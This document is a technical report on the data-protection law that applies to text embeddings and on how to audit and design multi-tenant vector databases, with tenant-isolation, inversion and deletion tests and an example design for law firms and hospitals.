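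When a patient asks for a copy of their data, the GDPR requires an intelligible answer, and a list of 1,536 numbers is not intelligible. A hospital that still has the notes can provide them and explain that it also stores embeddings. A company that has kept only vectors may be unable to tell which ones are the patient's. Article 11 then exempts it from most requests people can make about their data, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. This could be the original text, which the company could embed and match against its database.

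An operator corrects an error by embedding the corrected passage and removing the old vector. The Datenschutzkonferenz considers vector databases well suited to erasure because an operator can address and delete individual entries. However, a delete command does not always remove the vector from the database's files. Chakraborttii and colleagues, for example, recovered deleted vectors from ChromaDB. An operator who only marks a vector as deleted has a weak case that it has erased the data.

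It is less clear whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure, as Chakraborttii and colleagues propose. If nobody can decrypt the vectors by realistic means, the data left on disk is arguably anonymous. But the EDPB stresses that encryption is reversible by design, and that holders must consider whether someone could decrypt the data even without currently having the key. A forgotten copy of the key in a backup would defeat the argument. The draft doesn't settle the point, because it expressly gives no guidance on how to interpret legal duties to erase original data.

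After a breach, a processor must inform the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. Unauthorised access counts as a breach even if nobody copied the data, so customers in a case like the Qdrant breach can't wait for proof of copying. If thieves took only vectors, the controller would have to judge how much text they could recover, and it would be difficult to dismiss vectors of short patient notes as harmless.

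A breach can also change whether embeddings count as personal data. Suppose a company shared vectors under a secret rotation and considered them anonymous for the recipient. If the rotation matrix leaks, that assessment may no longer hold. The EDPB says the entity that suffered the incident must then work out its role and whether it has to notify anyone.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

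The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU, but *EDPS v SRB* does not bind its courts. In its guidance, the UK regulator asks whether someone could be identified by a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with ordinary research resources and normally no specialist hacking skills. Such a person may be unable to train an inversion model, but running a published one is much easier.

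California's Consumer Privacy Act covers information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. Since 2025 it has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. The list doesn't name embeddings, but it makes it hard to argue that a vector falls outside the law just because it is a row of numbers. To treat data as de-identified, a business must also publicly commit not to re-identify it and bind recipients by contract.

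HIPAA, the US law on health records, allows health data to be de-identified in two ways. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Dropping the name field from the metadata doesn't clearly satisfy the first method if the name was also in the note that was embedded. Removing the identifiers before embedding the text is safer. Under the second method, an expert assessing vectors of unedited notes would have to take inversion into account.

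Biometric laws apply to some image and voice embeddings but not to ordinary text embeddings. Illinois protects voiceprints and scans of face geometry, and also information based on them that a company uses to identify someone, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". A face embedding in a login system fits that wording closely. The GDPR also treats biometric data as a special category when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely, so the same face embedding would need stronger justification than one that only sorts photographs by subject.

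## What should a security audit and a system design require?

An audit should check that vectors get the same protection as the text they came from, and a system design should have the database itself enforce the boundary between tenants. Some recent guidance covers vector databases explicitly, but the standards auditors use most often contain only general rules on access, encryption and deletion, so auditors have to decide how those rules apply to vectors.

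### Explicit requirements

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. One entry is about vector databases. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists leaks between tenants and embedding inversion among the risks, and recommends four measures:

- partition the data and control access to it in detail
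- accept documents only from trusted sources, and check them for hidden content
- label data by sensitivity, and review datasets that combine several sources
- keep detailed logs of retrievals that nobody can alter

None of these deals with inversion directly. The entry contains nothing about encrypting vectors, withholding them from users or deleting them.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. The entry is now LLM09:2026 and its scope is unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It fell from eighth place to ninth in a ranking based three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on incidents from public vulnerability databases. The lower rank is weak evidence of lower risk, because a theft of vectors from a private system may never appear in a public database.

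OWASP also publishes the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which is more useful for an audit because each of its 191 requirements is meant to be testable. One of its twelve chapters covers memory, embeddings and vector databases. The standard has three levels, and OWASP recommends level 2 for systems that process personal data and level 3 for regulated industries and high-value targets. OWASP's *付録 D* ("Appendix D"), from an earlier draft, lists deletion from embeddings, logs and backups as one control and warns against encrypting a database but leaving the embeddings unencrypted.

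FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has the most specific controls. Its catalogue for vector databases calls for access checks on every kind of query, forbids returning stored vectors to users who search, and limits embedding to encoders that the organisation has approved. A test in the catalogue's development version requires the service to check that requesters may access any metadata field they filter by. That test alone would not catch queries without a filter, which are the most dangerous kind.

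### General requirements

| Standard | General rule | What the auditor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Enforce access rights, encrypt data, and prevent leaks through shared resources | Whether a shared index counts as a shared resource |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Classify information, restrict access to it, and delete it when it is no longer needed | Whether a vector has the same classification as its text |
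| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess and manage the risks of AI systems | Whether the vector database is part of the AI system |
| SOC 2 | Restrict access to systems and data | Whether the company's description of its system includes the vectors, their backups and the database host |

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US government systems that many companies also use. *Vector DB*, an unofficial guide, applies four of its controls to vector databases: AC-3 (access enforcement), SC-4 (shared resources), SC-8 (data in transit) and SC-28 (data at rest). SC-4 mainly covers data that one user leaves in memory or on disk, where another user could find it. It therefore fits deleted vectors that remain in storage better than it fits a search that returns the wrong tenant's record. AC-3 covers that kind of search.

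An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may apply to only part of a company, and the company selects its controls after assessing its own risks. A customer should therefore ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls and justifies any omissions. A SOC 2 report always covers security, but it covers the disposal of confidential information only if the company included the confidentiality criteria. The report can also exclude the database host's controls. A "type 1" report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a "type 2" report also assesses whether they worked over a period.

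OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that links 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in established frameworks. An auditor can cite it to support an interpretation of those frameworks, but it doesn't add requirements to them. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, argues that governance documents don't prove that controls work. Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing, but the point is sound because a company can have a good policy on access to vectors and still forget a filter.

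### Find and classify every copy

The audit starts with a list of every copy of the vectors. Besides the live index, there may be replicas, write logs, caches, backups, and copies for testing or analytics. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also tell auditors to check that the audit's scope explicitly includes AI functions.

For each copy, the auditor records which encoder produced the vectors, whether the text is stored with them, who holds the encryption key and when the copy expires. Comparing counts can reveal forgotten data. If a law firm has 5,000 chunks in its document store and 5,600 vectors in the index, the extra 600 may come from documents the firm has deleted.

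Each copy then gets the same classification as its source text. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to vector database security* gives the same advice. A backup that contains both leases and patients' notes needs the protection that the notes require.

An audit should also check access rights, because software can drop them when it copies documents into a vector database. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Architecture of Embeddings* (2026) reports, without figures, that imports almost never preserve permissions from SharePoint, Confluence or Google Drive. An auditor can take 50 restricted documents and compare who may open each one at the source with who can find it through search. The auditor can then revoke a test user's access at the source and measure how long the index takes to reflect the change.

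### Try to cross the boundary

Next, the auditor traces the tenant's identity from the login to the database. The server should take that identity from its own record of who logged in. If a tenant identifier also appears in the web address or a field of the request, the auditor replaces it with another test tenant's identifier, then tries an empty value, no value, and values with quotation marks or wildcards. Every altered request should fail or return only the user's own data.

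Arceo and Narsing's software checks permission when a request arrives, when the server looks up which database to use, and when it reads from storage. It denies access unless a rule grants it. The auditor should trace background jobs and AI agents the same way, since they may run under accounts with broader rights. The auditor should also find out who can edit the field that records a chunk's owner, because changing it can move a document to another tenant.

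To test tenant isolation, the auditor creates two test tenants, A and B, and stores an invented sentence for A, such as "The Halvard lease ends on 9 June 2031." Logged in as B, the auditor then tries to retrieve it by every available route, including vector search, keyword search, fetching by identifier, file previews, chat attachments, conversation history, cached answers and exports. If the tenant filter is missing, searching for the exact sentence should return A's record as the top result.

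Tenant A also has to try every route, because if A can't find the sentence either, tenant B's failure may only mean that the route is broken. The auditor also checks whether responses include raw vectors or precise scores, and whether the application gives the same refusal for a forbidden record as for one that doesn't exist.

### Invert, delete and check the logs

A security audit should include an inversion test on a sample of the operator's own data to estimate what a thief could learn from the vectors. The sample should have the same mix of text lengths as the database and exclude any text used to train the attack. The auditor counts the names, diagnoses and amounts that the attack recovers, then repeats the test with each text's vector replaced by another text's. The second count shows how many of these details the attack would recover without the right vector.

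If the operator adds noise to the vectors or rotates them, the auditor should also retrain the attack on altered vectors. Recovering patients' names is strong evidence that the vectors need the same protection as the notes, but an attack that recovers nothing does little to show that the vectors are safe, because a thief may have a better one.

To test deletion, the auditor stores a record, exports its vector in the form the database keeps, and deletes the record in the usual way. The auditor needs the stored form because a database may rescale or compress vectors, so the original bytes might not appear in its files. The auditor then searches index files, logs, caches and replicas for the record's identifier, text and vector, and repeats the search after the database's scheduled clean-up.

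The test should include restoring a backup made before the deletion. The deleted record will come back unless the operator keeps a list of deletions and repeats them after each restore. Customers of a managed service usually can't read its files, so they have to ask the operator for its clean-up schedule and test results. Most teams have no tested procedure for deleting vectors, according to tianpan.co.

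The last step covers the operator's access. The auditor lists every person and automated account that can read across tenants, and checks when each credential last changed. An administrator then pages through a test collection while the auditor checks that this creates a log entry and triggers an alert. Logs that record only changes would miss the read, and an administrator who can edit the logs could remove the entry. Logs that contain full queries or vectors are another copy of tenant data to protect.

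For services that add noise to similarity scores, Burnat proposes a way to check logs without trusting the operator. The operator publishes a fingerprint of its encoder and settings before the audit period, then records queries in an append-only ledger. At least one honest customer gives the auditor receipts for its queries, and the auditor checks that those queries appear in the ledger.

### How much a clean result proves

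If a fault leaks in a share p of queries, the chance that n independent probes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n probes without a leak, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Probes without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Chance of missing a fault that leaks in 0.2% of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8% | 93% |
| 300 | 1% | 55% |
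| 1,500 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

MemClaw's operators confirmed their repair with 36 forbidden requests, and Arceo and Narsing tested their access check with 300 queries. Even if all those requests were independent, tests of this size could not rule out leak rates of 8% and 1%, respectively. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service with 100,000 searches a month would leak about 100 times a month.

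Real faults rarely occur at random. A preview function without a permission check may leak every time, but 3,000 probes of the search function would never reveal it. If one of 500 customers has a wrong setting, an auditor who picks a customer at random for each of 300 probes has the same 55% chance of missing it. Testing each customer once takes 500 probes and is certain to include the faulty one. Covering every route and every customer once is therefore better than repeating the same search thousands of times.

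Enforcement in the database is better evidence than any of these samples because it also applies to queries that nobody thought to test. With PostgreSQL's row-level security, the auditor can read the rule, confirm that it covers every table with customer data, and check that the application's account is not exempt. The auditor then sends a query with no tenant filter, as a developer might by mistake. If the rule works, the database returns only the current tenant's rows, or no rows if the application has not set a tenant.

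The auditor still has to check that the application sets the right tenant and that the access rule is fine-grained enough to separate tenants. ScyllaDB, for example, checks permissions before a vector query reaches the index, but those permissions cover whole tables, so they separate tenants only if each tenant has its own tables.

### A design for 500 law firms and two hospitals

Suppose a software company sells document search to 500 small law firms and two hospitals. Each law firm has about 5,000 page-length chunks, and the hospitals store many short notes about patients. The following design is one reasonable choice, and its time periods are starting points.

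| | The 500 law firms | Each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One PostgreSQL database with row-level security | Its own cluster in a separate cloud account |
| Keys | The software firm holds the disk and backup keys, and a separate key for each law firm's passages | The hospital controls all the keys |
| Retention | Weekly clean-up of deleted records, backups for 30 days | Daily clean-up, backups for 7 days, no cache of answers |
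| Encoder | A commercial service whose contract forbids keeping or reusing the text | An encoder that runs inside the hospital's cluster |

The law firms' 2.5 million vectors take up about 15 GB at 1,536 numbers each, so one database can hold them all. Each firm has only 5,000 vectors, so PostgreSQL can filter by tenant before the search and doesn't need an HNSW graph. The application has to set the tenant for each transaction, because it may reuse a database connection that last served another firm.

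Encrypting the passages separately protects against someone who copies the database but not the keys. The thief would still get the vectors, but published attacks recover little reliable detail from page-length text. When a law firm leaves, the software firm deletes that law firm's records and destroys its key, which makes the passages in old backups unreadable. However, PostgreSQL can't run keyword searches on encrypted passages.

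If the software firm already uses Pinecone, it could give each law firm a namespace instead. Pinecone charges for each search by namespace size. With 100 tenants of 1 GB each, searching one tenant's namespace costs 1 read unit, while searching a single shared namespace with a filter costs 100. The server would have to derive the namespace from the login.

Some law firms may want stricter separation. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, reports that each customer workspace has separate collections and storage. A firm that handles takeovers could reasonably pay for the same.

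The hospitals get separate clusters because their notes are the most sensitive text in the system and the easiest to reconstruct. Two extra clusters are affordable, but they only help if the software firm's staff use different credentials for each one, preferably temporary credentials that the hospital approves and logs. Otherwise, a single stolen password could give access to every cluster. Inside each cluster, row-level security can limit hospital staff to the records of patients they treat.

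If the hospital runs the encoder in its own cluster, no outside provider receives the notes. This doesn't prevent inversion, because someone who steals the vectors can download the same encoder if it is public. The software should therefore replace patients' names with codes before embedding a note and keep the patient's identifier in a separate field. A doctor who has already opened a patient's record can search within it by that identifier, so the name doesn't need to be in the vector.

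The hospitals can delete backups after a week because they can rebuild the vectors from the notes in their medical records system. Saved conversations with the search assistant need an expiry date too. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging such memory when it is no longer needed.

The design leaves out noise because a retrained attack may defeat it. It also leaves out encrypted search because of the extra computation, though a hospital that does not trust its cloud provider's administrators might still accept that.

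### Public and low-risk text

Strict isolation is wasteful for text that anyone can read, because an attacker who inverts the vector of a statute recovers only public text. Pinecone suggests metadata filtering when tenant isolation "isn't a strict requirement", and a public collection doesn't need a tenant filter at all.

Suppose all 500 law firms want to search the same published judgments, which make up 20,000 chunks. One shared copy of the vectors takes up about 123 MB, while 500 separate copies would take up 61 GB. The software firm can use any commercial encoder for these judgments and needs no separate keys.

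A shared collection of judgments still needs controls on who can add or change documents, because a false judgment could mislead every customer. A lawyer who looks up the disclosure rules for takeovers may reveal a client's plans, so query logs and cached answers need the same protection as the law firm's own files. A firm's notes on a judgment also need that protection, as does its list of saved judgments, which may show what case it is preparing.

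A metadata filter and ordinary disk encryption are enough for private text that would do no real harm if it leaked, such as blank forms or a canteen menu. Someone has to look at the text and label it as low-risk before the software embeds it. Any document without a label should go into the customer's protected data.
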